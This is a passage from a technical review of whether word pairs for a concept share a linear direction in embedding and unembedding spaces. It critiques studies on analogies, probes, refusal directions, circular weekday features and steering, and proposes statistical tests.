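Guo and colleagues also followed BERT, an older language model from Google, through its training. Before any training, the cosine was 0.9884 with the true descriptions and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, so the high value was not evidence of additive structure. After 20,000 steps, the cosine had fallen to 0.88 with the true descriptions and 0.77 with shuffled ones. They infer that additive structure emerges from training.

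Their retrieval results complicate this conclusion. Before training, the model placed the correct embedding among the nearest five in 44% of cases, compared with 4% with shuffled descriptions, and it did no better after a million training steps. The untrained model probably scored well because sentences about the same concepts share many words, and even a random network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Beating a shuffled baseline therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, so an untrained copy of the model is a useful additional control.

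### Repetitions on newer models

Lee and colleagues stress that such results are specific to a model, so the leave-one-out test needs repeating on others. Nobody appears to have repeated it with all 27 concepts on a model from 2025 or 2026, but there is one partial repetition.

Marinov and colleagues ran the test on their 28 contrasts between eight European languages and on three other concepts, including male/female. The newest of their three models is Qwen3-4B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2025. Like Park and colleagues, they used single-token words and the causal inner product, with random word pairs as the baseline. They took the word pairs for the language contrasts from a bilingual lexicon for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for Dutch, Swedish, Portuguese and Italian.

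Most of the reported results are for Qwen3-4B. The random pairs had an average projection near zero, and the counterfactual pairs were again shifted toward higher values. The male/female pairs were clearly separated from the random baseline, while most language contrasts partly overlapped with it. The separation was weakest for closely related or less well represented languages. For example, Dutch/Swedish shifted less than English/French, though still more than expected by chance.

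This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to LLaMA-2. But Marinov and colleagues also rely on histograms without a summary statistic, and their baseline is just as weak. The problem of separate classes is especially likely to affect language contrasts, because the words of a language may cluster together whether or not each one has a translation in the list. The Dutch/Swedish result may be weak because the two languages are close together in the model, or because the list was short. A shorter list lowers leave-one-out projections even when the pairs agree equally well.

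Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, studied all 27 of Park and colleagues' concepts in other models, including Pythia, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the model's representations of the paired words and compared its weights with the concept's difference vector. The two matched closely within a concept and much less between concepts. The same pairs supply both the classifier and the difference vector, so this comparison does not show whether a pair agrees with a direction estimated without it. Liu and colleagues did not set out to test that, because they think earlier work, including that of Park and colleagues, had already shown that it does.

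## Which concepts show a shared direction, and why?

In word2vec, pairs of inflected words agreed much better than shuffled pairs, while pairs linked by general knowledge did only slightly better. Fournier and colleagues took the same measurements on five other sets of vectors. GloVe learns from text alone, as word2vec does, while dict2vec also uses dictionary definitions and Numberbatch also uses ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. The other two sets are the input token embeddings of BERT and GPT-2.

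### Six sets of vectors compared

The table gives the average Pairing Consistency Score (PCS) for each type of BATS relation, with the mean pairwise cosine c in brackets. A PCS of 0.5 means the true pairs are no better aligned than shuffled ones.

| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 (0.295) | 0.679 (0.156) | 0.559 (0.198) | 0.539 (0.031) |
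| GloVe | 0.860 (0.345) | 0.710 (0.237) | 0.623 (0.255) | 0.550 (0.004) |
| dict2vec | 0.700 (0.099) | 0.630 (0.079) | 0.628 (0.213) | 0.534 (0.024) |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 (0.357) | 0.805 (0.224) | 0.674 (0.251) | 0.552 (0.034) |
| BERT tokens | 0.821 (0.217) | 0.632 (0.178) | 0.569 (0.151) | 0.517 (0.016) |
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.651 (0.097) | 0.732 (0.270) | 0.513 (0.071) | 0.508 (0.011) |

In five of the six sets, inflectional relations such as student/students have the highest PCS, followed by derivational relations such as life/lifeless and then encyclopedic relations such as Athens/Greece. Lexicographic relations, which include synonyms, antonyms and parts of things, have the lowest PCS in all six sets, never above 0.552.

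Ranking the relations by c would give a different order. In dict2vec, the encyclopedic differences have more than twice the c of the inflectional ones (0.213 against 0.099) but a lower PCS. Encyclopedic relations also score higher than derivational ones on c in four of the six sets, but never on PCS. Much of the agreement among encyclopedic differences probably comes from words clustering by class, which shuffling leaves intact.

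GPT-2 is the exception, with more consistent derivational relations than inflectional ones. It is also the most relevant model in the table because it predicts the next token and its input vectors are also its unembedding vectors. Tokenization may explain part of the result. If a derived word is split into its stem and a suffix, its vector might be the average of the two. Assuming all the stem and suffix vectors are unrelated and equally long, the differences for words with the same suffix would have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, compared with about 0.17 when the pairs are shuffled. The PCS would then be high even if the model had learned nothing about the suffix.

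### What newer models show

These results date from 2020, and no one appears to have published the same comparison for the unembedding vectors of a recent large model. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists gender, translation, morphology, plurals and country/capital as linear in the final layer of LLaMA-2, and part/whole as not observed. This agrees with the table on the strongest and weakest concepts, but the survey's list is based on Park and colleagues' projection test, which does a poor job of separating true word pairs from shuffled ones.

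A newer study seems to confirm the ranking. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and tested GloVe and two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They call a relation linear if there are two matrices L and R such that, for word vectors x and y,

L x + R y = 0 if the words are related, and not otherwise

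If the cone claim holds, such matrices exist for the related pairs, because partners that differ only along v become identical when the component along v is removed from both. But the definition allows many other matrices. Inflectional and derivational relations had an error of zero in all three models. Average errors were between 0.45 and 0.47 for encyclopedic relations and between 0.81 and 0.92 for lexicographic relations. Part/whole had one of the highest errors, at 1.11 to 1.30.

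The zeros are much weaker evidence than they look. The study used wrongly matched pairs as a constraint when fitting the matrices, but it did not test the matrices on held-out pairs or refit them on shuffled lists. The lists of derived words contain 101 to 202 pairs, while two GloVe vectors joined end to end have 600 entries. For a one-to-one list that short, matrices that fit every pair exactly should exist even if the vectors are random.

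The errors for the other relations have a similar problem. Suppose the list of things and colours links "banana" to both "green" and "yellow", and "grass" only to "green". Writing (x; y) for two vectors joined end to end,

(grass; yellow) = (grass; green) + (banana; yellow) − (banana; green)

Any matrices that give zero for the three related pairs on the right must also give zero for "grass" and "yellow", which are unrelated, so an exact fit is impossible whatever the vectors are. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report higher errors for pairs such as "banana" and "green", and for relations in which words have several partners. They attribute this to the way models encode such relations, but the structure of the lists alone would produce such errors. The study therefore adds little to the evidence on shared directions.

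### Why word counts could make differences parallel

The training of word2vec and GloVe does not require the differences between paired word vectors to be parallel. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) work out which patterns of word use would make them parallel anyway.

Their explanation starts from the fact that word2vec vectors approximate co-occurrence statistics. The dot product of the vector for "king" with the context vector of another word w is roughly the logarithm of how much more often w appears near "king" than chance would predict, minus a constant. (word2vec learns two vectors per word, and the context vector here is the one for w as a neighbour of other words.) Subtracting the same expression for "queen" leaves

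(queen − king) · w = log [p(w | queen) / p(w | king)]

where p(w | queen) is the probability of finding w near "queen". The difference vectors for "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman" are therefore identical if these ratios match for every word w in the vocabulary. For example, if "she" is ten times as common near "queen" as near "king", it must also be ten times as common near "woman" as near "man".

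Ethayarajh and colleagues also state the condition in terms of how often the words in the analogy occur near each other. They define the *co-occurrence shifted pointwise mutual information* of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] + log p(x, y)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each word alone. Under the theorem's assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. If csPMI is the same for king/queen and man/woman, those two sides of the quadrilateral formed by the four word vectors are equally long. If it is also the same for king/man and queen/woman, so are the other two sides. Under the theorem, the vectors form a parallelogram only if both equalities hold and all four vectors lie in one plane.

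The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the word counts perfectly, which real vectors don't. It also concerns vector differences that are identical across pairs. Under the cone claim, the differences can vary in length, so the logarithms of the ratios need only be proportional from pair to pair.

One test of the theory used csPMI values computed from Wikipedia for 14 categories of an older analogy benchmark. Vector arithmetic solved analogies less often in categories where csPMI varied more, with a correlation of −0.70 between variance and accuracy. Pairs of countries and capitals had a variance of 0.345 and an accuracy of 95%, while pairs of countries and currencies had a variance of 4.008 and an accuracy of 9%.

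That supports the theory only moderately, because words that are close to each other also tend to score better on the analogy test. Frequency is another confounder. The country and capital names had a median of about 3,400 co-occurrences, while the country and currency names had 19. Rare pairs have noisier vectors, so their analogies should fail more often even if the true ratios match. Some individual categories also don't fit the theory. Past-tense verbs had a much lower variance than family terms (1.022 against 2.897), yet a lower accuracy (65% against 84%).

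One observation favours the version with ratios over the version with csPMI. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that linear analogies persist even after researchers remove co-occurrences of the word pairs that exemplify them, such as "king" with "queen", from the training text. The csPMI of those pairs would be undefined, since it contains the logarithm of zero. But "king" and "queen" can still differ in how often they occur near "she" or "his", so the ratios remain defined.

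### How next-token training could do the same

For language models, the equation that links a difference vector to the log-odds of its two words serves the same purpose as the word-count equation. Two pairs have parallel difference vectors if every context shifts the odds of both pairs in the same proportion.

Jiang and colleagues built a simple model of language to show why training might produce shared directions. In it, each token has a value for every concept in a set of binary concepts, such as royal or not royal and male or female. A context determines some of these values but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender, so the language model has to learn how probable each gender is.

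Their explanation starts with contexts that leave gender open. It assumes that the odds of female to male in these contexts are the same whatever the other concepts are, which holds, for instance, if all concepts are independent. The difference between "queen" and "king" must then have the same dot product with each of these context vectors as the difference between "woman" and "man". The two differences are therefore identical within the subspace that the context vectors span, although they could differ outside it.

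The other part concerns contexts that determine the concept, such as those where the next word must be female. There, "king" should have probability zero, but the softmax rule never gives exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little further by lengthening the difference between "queen" and "king". Gradient descent, the standard training method, is known to settle on the direction that separates contexts calling for a female word from those calling for a male one by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, which are the same for "woman" and "man", so their difference grows in the same direction. In the long run, this shared growth outweighs whatever distinguished the pairs at the start.

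The proof covers a simplified problem with only two contexts, one for each value of the concept, and it holds the context vectors fixed. With an extra assumption about the starting values, Jiang and colleagues also allow the context vectors to train and show that the difference between them aligns with the word differences.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between a concept's difference vectors was between 0.97 and 1.00, even though the dependencies between concepts were random. These values are far higher than any in the table of word embeddings. One likely reason is that the two members of a simulated pair differ in exactly one concept by construction, which is rarely even close to true of real word pairs.

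Jiang and colleagues then checked LLaMA-2-7B in two ways:

- **Word differences.** Using Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, they found that the unembedding differences within a concept had "nontrivial alignment", while those of different concepts were almost orthogonal.
- **Contexts and words.** They took translated sentences from a collection of books in four language pairs and averaged the differences between the context vectors. The direction from French to Spanish contexts was more similar to the directions for related word concepts, such as French/Spanish, than to most others.

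The first result matches the theory's prediction, but the comparison is with other concepts rather than with shuffled partners. Two separate clusters of words would produce the same pattern. The second result is more distinctive because it links two kinds of vector that should align under the theory, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of language and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

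### Which relations should be consistent?

Both theories lead to the same question about a concept: does changing it affect the surrounding text in the same way for every word?

Word pairs that differ in tense or number mostly share a direction. "Yesterday she" makes "walked" more likely than "walk" for the same reason that it makes "asked" more likely than "ask". Similarly, "these" makes "students" more likely than "student", and "tables" more likely than "table". The particular verb or noun has little effect on this preference, so the vector differences between the paired words should be close to parallel.

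Part-whole pairs mostly don't share a direction. A text about a mechanic may favour "engine" over "car", but that doesn't tell us whether it favours "tree" over "forest". Synonyms are even less suitable, because the two words in a pair may not differ in any systematic way. "Sofa" and "couch" differ in other ways than "big" and "large" do. Antonyms differ clearly, but the difference varies from pair to pair. There is also no set order for the two words in an antonym pair, and reversed pairs push c towards zero.

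Derivational relations should fall in between. The suffix in "lifeless" has a regular meaning, but a derived word's meaning often drifts from its stem's, by an amount that varies from word to word. Encyclopedic relations are too mixed for a single prediction. Thing/colour pairs should share a direction poorly, but country/capital pairs should share one fairly well, because the contexts that require a city rather than a country are similar for Paris and Beijing.

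The table fits these predictions for inflections, which are the most consistent relations in five of the six sets, and for lexicographic relations, which are near chance in all six. The exception is GPT-2, where inflections have a low PCS of 0.651 and derivational relations score higher. This matters because Jiang and colleagues' theory is about models that predict the next token, and GPT-2 is the only such model in the table. Telling whether the result is peculiar to GPT-2 would require scores for larger models.

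The fit is also less impressive because the ranking was known before anyone applied these theories to it. A fairer test would measure from text how much each relation's shift in context depends on the word, then check whether this predicts the PCS of all 40 BATS relations. It could also look for the specific causes of failure that the theories propose. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect open/closed and high/low not to form a parallelogram, however sensible the analogy, because "open" and "high" have several meanings and their counts mix all their uses.

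### Does frequency explain it instead?

Relations could also differ because some appear more often in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this on factual relations such as country/capital and company/CEO. They used the language models GPT-J and OLMo, whose training texts are public, and counted how often the two names in each fact occurred together in those texts.

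Their definition of linear is looser than a shared direction. They approximate what the model does between the subject ("France") and its prediction ("Paris") by

o ≈ W s + b

where s is an internal vector for the subject at a middle layer and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object. They estimate the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of the relation. A constant difference is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged, so that every subject gets the same b added to it. In general, W can move each subject in a different direction.

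The score for fit is how often the model gives another subject's answer after the approximation is used to edit the first subject's vector. Across relations, this score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Scores averaged above 0.9 once the two had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo's seven-billion-parameter version, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo. This held both early and late in training.

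The model can also answer correctly without such a map. Given a few examples, OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. A star and its constellation occurred together only 21 times on average.

Frequency could therefore partly explain the weakness of encyclopedic relations, many of which involve rare names. It seems less able to explain why synonyms and antonyms score near chance, since many are common words. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to see whether linearity changes with it, so they cannot rule out that frequent relations are also simpler in other ways. Because their test does not constrain W, a relation could pass without its word pairs sharing any direction.

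*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of map to BATS. With a few exceptions, the full version, with both W and b, helped semantic and encyclopedic relations more than morphological ones. This result is compatible with morphology having the simpler geometry, but it does not measure parallelism.

### Antonyms on a single scale

If antonym pairs don't share a direction because each pair concerns something different, then pairs from the same scale should have more similar directions. "Good" and "bad" plausibly differ in the same respect as "great" and "awful", but not as "up" and "down".

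*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* relies on antonym pairs sharing a direction. For each of 28 scales, such as kind/cruel and foolish/wise, it takes ten antonym pairs, subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair, normalizes the differences to length one and averages them. The vectors come from the embedding matrices of three of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The resulting directions predict human ratings of 301 words reasonably well, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 show similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

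Such directions can work even if the pairs used to compute them agree only slightly. If the ten differences on a scale have a c of 0.1 and otherwise nothing in common, their average still has a cosine of 0.73 with the direction they share, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each pair. The match with human ratings therefore makes it likely that the antonym differences on a scale have something in common, but doesn't show that they are nearly parallel.

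The scales are also correlated with each other. Three dimensions capture between 40% and 55% of the variation in the words' positions on all 28 scales. Human ratings show a similar pattern, with three dimensions that correspond roughly to good/bad, strong/weak and active/passive. The direction shared by the kind/cruel pairs may therefore largely reflect a general contrast between good and bad. A stricter test would compare these pairs with pairs from other scales that also run from good to bad.

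### Good analogies without internal parallelograms

A study of recent models suggests that they can handle relations well without parallel differences. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six language models complete 846 word analogies that people had completed in an earlier experiment, then asked 390 people to rate a large share of the answers. Five of the six models' answers received higher average ratings than the human answers.

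For each analogy, the study computed the cosine between the two difference vectors, as in c. In GloVe, a higher cosine predicted a higher rating, with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. The coefficient was smaller in the internal vectors of the four open models. For words presented on their own, it was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and two Qwen3 models. It was lower still for words within the analogy. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the models represent the parallelogram internally.

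This doesn't contradict a shared direction for tense or number. The rated analogies covered relations such as part/whole, cause/effect and object/state, for which both theories predict weak agreement. The study also used vectors from the models' internal layers, where Jiang and colleagues' theory does not apply. It tested whether parallelism tracks human ratings, not whether parallelism exceeds a baseline of shuffled pairs.

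## How can one direction be told from several?

Very different arrangements of difference vectors can have the same mean pairwise cosine, c. So a concept's word pairs might not share one direction even if c were 0.6, which is well above the average for any type of relation in the six sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues measured.

### Four structures with the same average

Take a concept with 50 pairs. Half of the difference vectors point exactly along a direction u and the other half exactly along a direction v, and the cosine between u and v is 0.2. Of the 1,225 cosines between differences, 600 compare two members of the same group and equal 1, while 625 compare members of different groups and equal 0.2. The average is 0.59. The mean direction runs halfway between u and v, and every difference has the same cosine with it:

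(1 + 0.2) / √(2 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.77

Leaving each pair out of the average only lowers its cosine with the mean direction to 0.76, so all 50 pairs would pass a leave-one-out test. Two groups at right angles would also pass. Yet every pair is at least 39 degrees from the mean direction, and u and v are 78 degrees apart. A set with a single shared direction and unrelated noise would give the same leave-one-out result if the cosine between any two of its differences were 0.59.

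Besides forming two groups or following one noisy direction, the differences could lie in a *low-dimensional subspace*, where each is a shared part plus some mixture of a few other components. For instance, male/female pairs might also differ in age and formality, by amounts that vary from pair to pair. The direction could also change gradually with some property of the word, such as its frequency.

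The table shows what each structure would look like with many pairs and c = 0.6. The subspace example has three extra components. In the gradual-change example, the differences are spread evenly over 138 degrees in a plane.

| Structure | Cosines between differences | Cosines with the mean direction | What remains after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction plus noise | All close to 0.6 | All 0.77 | Spread thinly over many directions |
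| Two groups | Half are 1, half are 0.2 | All 0.77 | All along one direction, u − v |
| Low-dimensional subspace | Spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 | All 0.77 | Split equally among three directions |
| Gradual change | Range from −0.75 to 1 | Range from 0.36 to 1 | 90% along one direction, 10% along another |

### The cosines between pairs

The simplest check is to plot a histogram of the cosines between all pairs of differences. A single peak near c fits one direction plus noise, and two peaks suggest two groups.

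Noise can hide the peaks, because two bell curves of equal size and width merge into one peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. Two peaks also don't prove that there are two groups. If the unshared part of each difference points in a random direction within a plane, the cosines range from 0.2 to 1 and are most common near both ends. The full table of cosines, with similar pairs placed next to each other, helps tell groups from a plane. Groups appear as blocks of high values, while a plane produces values that fall off gradually.

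Eleven pairs give only 55 cosines, and one unusual pair contributes ten of them, enough to look like a small second peak in a histogram. Four pairs give six cosines, which is too few for a histogram.

### Singular values without the mean

The next check asks whether the parts that the pairs do not all share have a structure of their own:

1. Scale every difference to length one. Otherwise, parallel differences of unequal length would leave a remainder along their common direction, which would look like a second dimension.
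2. Subtract the average of the scaled differences from each of them.
3. Compute the singular values of the result, square them, and divide each square by their sum. This gives the share of the remainder along each direction.
4. Repeat the procedure many times with equally many random word pairs from the same model, and see whether the largest shares for the concept exceed those for random pairs.

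If the noise were isotropic, the largest share for 50 pairs would be about 2.5% in 4,096 dimensions and 4% in 300. Real vectors are less evenly spread, so the baseline should come from the model. If 50 pairs fell into two equal groups, with an average cosine of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between them, about 30% of the remainder would lie along one direction. The groups should therefore be easy to detect, even though c is only 0.3.

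The test can't distinguish two groups of pairs from gradual change, because both put most of the remainder along one direction. Telling them apart requires plotting each pair's position along that direction, where groups form clumps and gradual change gives a continuous spread.

A large singular value may also have nothing to do with the concept. If half of the male/female pairs also differ in formality, formality will show up as an extra direction. The words at the two ends of that direction may show what it represents.

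Subtracting the mean leaves n pairs with at most n − 1 nonzero singular values. Four pairs have at most three, and one unusual pair can make the first much larger than the others.

### Groups fixed in advance

A stricter approach is to divide the pairs before looking at the vectors, for example into regular and irregular plurals. One then compares the average cosine within each group, w₁ and w₂, with the average cosine between the groups, b. Noise lowers all three values, but it is possible to correct for that. If each group has its own direction plus unrelated noise, the cosine between the two directions is

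b / √(w₁ w₂)

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 0.3. A b of 0.27 would then mean that the two directions have a cosine of 0.9 and are nearly the same, while a b of 0.06 would mean a cosine of 0.2. Reassigning the pairs to the groups at random and recomputing the gap between b and the within-group cosines shows whether chance could explain it. To detect gradual change, one can sort the words into several bands, say by frequency, and check whether the cosine between bands falls as the bands get further apart.

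The groups have to be fixed in advance because a clustering algorithm will find groups even in pure noise, and testing those groups on the same vectors would make them look real. Having few pairs is again a problem. Eleven pairs can be divided into groups of five and six in 462 ways, so a permutation test can give a small p-value, but the group of five has only ten cosines within it. Four pairs can be divided into two groups of two in only three ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3.

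A *transfer test* on the same groups measures the cosine between the direction estimated from one group and each difference in the other. In the example with u and v, this cosine is 0.2, while a leave-one-out test within either group gives 1. The two directions being compared should be estimated from the same number of pairs, since an estimate from fewer pairs is noisier.

### Relations that split by topic

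The studies below show that the alternatives to a single direction occur in related settings, but none applied these checks to the unembedding vectors of counterfactual pairs.

In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) collected 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations and clustered their difference vectors without using the relation labels. If each relation had its own single direction, its pairs should have formed one cluster. They scored the result with the V-measure, which is 1 if each cluster contains one relation and each relation falls into one cluster. Word2vec scored highest of the four main sets of static word embeddings, at about 0.36.

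That low score does not show how much the relations differed. About 90% of the pairs for verbs in the first and third person (accept/accepts) were in a single cluster. Part/whole pairs split by topic into separate clusters, including ones for weapons, dwellings and vehicles. The study also measured how widely each relation's pairs were spread across the clusters, using an entropy that is 0 if all the pairs are in one cluster. In word2vec, this entropy was between 0.05 and 0.09 for inflections and between 0.40 and 0.49 for semantic relations.

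The true difference between part/whole and inflected pairs is probably larger. Vylomova and colleagues divided each entropy by the logarithm of the number of pairs, and they used at most 80 clusters. The 2,825 part/whole pairs therefore couldn't score above 0.55, while a list of 100 inflected pairs could reach 0.95. But a topical cluster doesn't prove that a contrast has its own direction within that topic. Pairs such as airplane/cockpit may cluster because the words are about aircraft, or because several pairs share a word.

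Sub-groups can also come from mixed word senses or badly matched pairs. Vylomova and colleagues found that study/studies, run/runs and like/likes had ended up in the wrong clusters because these words can be nouns, verbs or other parts of speech. Union/reunion is a badly matched pair if "union" means a trade union. One should therefore read the pairs in the smaller group before concluding that a concept has two directions.

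Vylomova and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell nine relations apart, and it identified part/whole differences with an F-score of 0.97 (an average of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). So a relation can split into many clusters and still be easy to separate from other relations. When they added random word pairs to the test, precision for part/whole fell to 0.13, so most of the pairs the classifier accepted as part/whole were wrong. Training it on reversed and shuffled pairs as counterexamples raised precision to 0.95.

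### Transfer between kinds of image

The clearest transfer test comes from vision. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied ten concepts in 46 models that turn images into vectors. For the step from two to three, they used four kinds of image: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each kind, they paired images of two with images of three to minimize the total distance between partners. They then compared the difference between each pair's vectors with the average difference for the other pairs of the same kind, and with the average for each other kind. They used random pairs of images as the baseline.

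Of the 2,530 tests within one kind of image, 99.1% were significantly above the baseline, compared with 52.2% of the 13,984 tests between kinds. Transfer between kinds succeeded in 99.3% of tests for dog/horse, where the kinds of image differ in style, such as photos and sketches, but in 46.9% for two/three and 18.3% for dry/wet. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern "fragmented linearity". The table shows the cosines for two/three in two of the models.

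| Model | Within one kind of image | Between kinds of image | Transfers above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 0.45 to 0.59 | At most 0.05 | 4 of 12 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 12 of 12 |

A significant transfer shows that two directions have something in common, but they may still be far from identical. By the study's definition, CLIP's direction for two/three is not fragmented, because all 12 transfers beat the baseline. But when each cosine between kinds of image is divided by the cosine within the target kind, which roughly removes the effect of noise, the results average about 0.3. This corresponds to directions about 73 degrees apart, close to the two-group example.

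The baseline is also weak, since separate clusters of twos and threes would beat it no matter how one matches the images, so the 99.1% isn't strong evidence about matched partners. Sonthalia and colleagues also concede that their counterfactual pairs are only approximate.

They also found that models with more agreement within each kind of image had more agreement across kinds, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.89 depending on the concept. They took this as a sign that better models move towards shared directions. That may be right, but less noisy differences would raise both measures even if the angles between the directions stayed the same.

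Language models may fragment concepts less, since the word "three" appears in texts about both fingers and digits. This is an open question for most concepts.

### Several directions for refusal

Research on chat models has found a similar structure for *refusal*, when a model declines a request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal by subtracting the average internal activation for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that call for that kind of refusal. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero. Refusals based on content tended to group together, separately from refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

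A cosine of 0.5 may come from the study's design rather than from a substantial common core. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of ordinary prompts. If all the averages had the same length and were otherwise unrelated, this alone would give any two of those ten directions a cosine of 0.5. The grouping is better evidence, because a shared pool doesn't explain why the directions for some kinds of refusal are closer than others.

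*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the activations and found, in every model it tested, "concept cones" of up to five dimensions in which all the sampled directions affected refusal. A concept cone contains every combination of several directions with non-negative weights, whereas the cone in Park and colleagues' definition contains only the positive multiples of one vector.

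### Directions that change with the word

The map o ≈ Ws + b, which approximates a model's step from a subject's vector s to its answer's vector o, allows the difference o − s to vary from word to word.

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) compared the full map with a constant shift on 47 relations in the language model GPT-J. The full map reproduced the model's answers better for all four types of relation they studied. For the morphological relations in BATS, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* found that multiplying by W without adding b gave GPT-J's answer in 90% of cases, while two versions of a constant shift failed to reproduce these relations.

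This is weaker evidence than it looks against a shared direction for inflections, the relations that agree best in most word embeddings. Because s comes from a middle layer and o from the last one, W also has to map between two layers that may represent the same word differently. A constant shift could fail for that reason even if the unembedding differences for student/students and table/tables were parallel. Testing for gradual change requires taking both words' vectors from the same place in the model.

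### Weekdays and months

For some relations, the word pairs can't all share a single direction, whatever vectors a model uses. The steps from each day of the week to the next form a loop, so their seven difference vectors add up to zero. Positive multiples of a single nonzero vector can't add up to zero, so the cone claim is false for "next day". It is false for "next month" for the same reason.

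Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, in calendar order, instead of along a single direction. They trained or reused sparse autoencoders, grouped components that pointed in similar directions, and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed.

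Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. A point on a circle meets this condition because its two coordinates constrain each other. Real data fit the definition only approximately, so they scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how closely each group met it. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

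The circles also affect the models' answers. On 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. When the researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another point on the circle, the answers shifted accordingly. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 questions right, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

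Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the circle in newer experiments but disputed that it is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the representation towards Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and that phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven points on a circle rule out a single direction just as a continuous ring does.

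If the seven days formed a regular heptagon, the difference between each day and the next would be rotated 51 degrees from the previous difference. The mean pairwise cosine would be −0.17, the lowest possible for seven vectors, and every difference would have a leave-one-out cosine of −1. These values depend on including the whole cycle. A list with only Monday/Tuesday, Tuesday/Wednesday and Wednesday/Thursday would have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.34, about the same as the average for inflections in GloVe.

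## Does agreement predict how well a direction works as a probe or steering vector?

People usually estimate a concept direction either to read the concept from a context or to change it in the model's output. At the last layer, a short calculation shows how well the direction will work for either purpose on a given word pair. For earlier layers, the only evidence comes from experiments, most of which use pairs of texts instead of pairs of words.

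### Steering at the last layer

The log-odds between the two words of pair i are λ(x) · dᵢ, where dᵢ is the pair's difference vector. Park and colleagues make a steering vector by multiplying the concept direction v by Σ⁻¹, the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They then add t times this vector to the context vector, which changes the log-odds to

(λ(x) + t Σ⁻¹v) · dᵢ = λ(x) · dᵢ + t ⟨v, dᵢ⟩

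Here ⟨v, dᵢ⟩ is the causal inner product, which gives the pair's projection onto the concept direction. Steering therefore shifts the pair's log-odds by exactly this projection times the steering strength t. If v is estimated from the other pairs only, ⟨v, dᵢ⟩ is the leave-one-out projection, so each value in Park and colleagues' histograms predicts how much steering would shift a held-out pair's log-odds per unit of t.

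At a steering strength of 0.4, a pair with a projection of 7 gains 2.8 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of its second word by about 16. For a pair with a projection of −7, steering divides those odds by the same factor. If a concept had no shared direction, the leave-one-out projections would scatter around zero, and steering would wrongly lower the odds of the second word for about half of the held-out pairs.

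This calculation assumes only the softmax rule. Park and colleagues prove that if the cone claim also holds, steering shifts the odds for every pair of the concept in the intended direction and leaves the odds for separable concepts unchanged.

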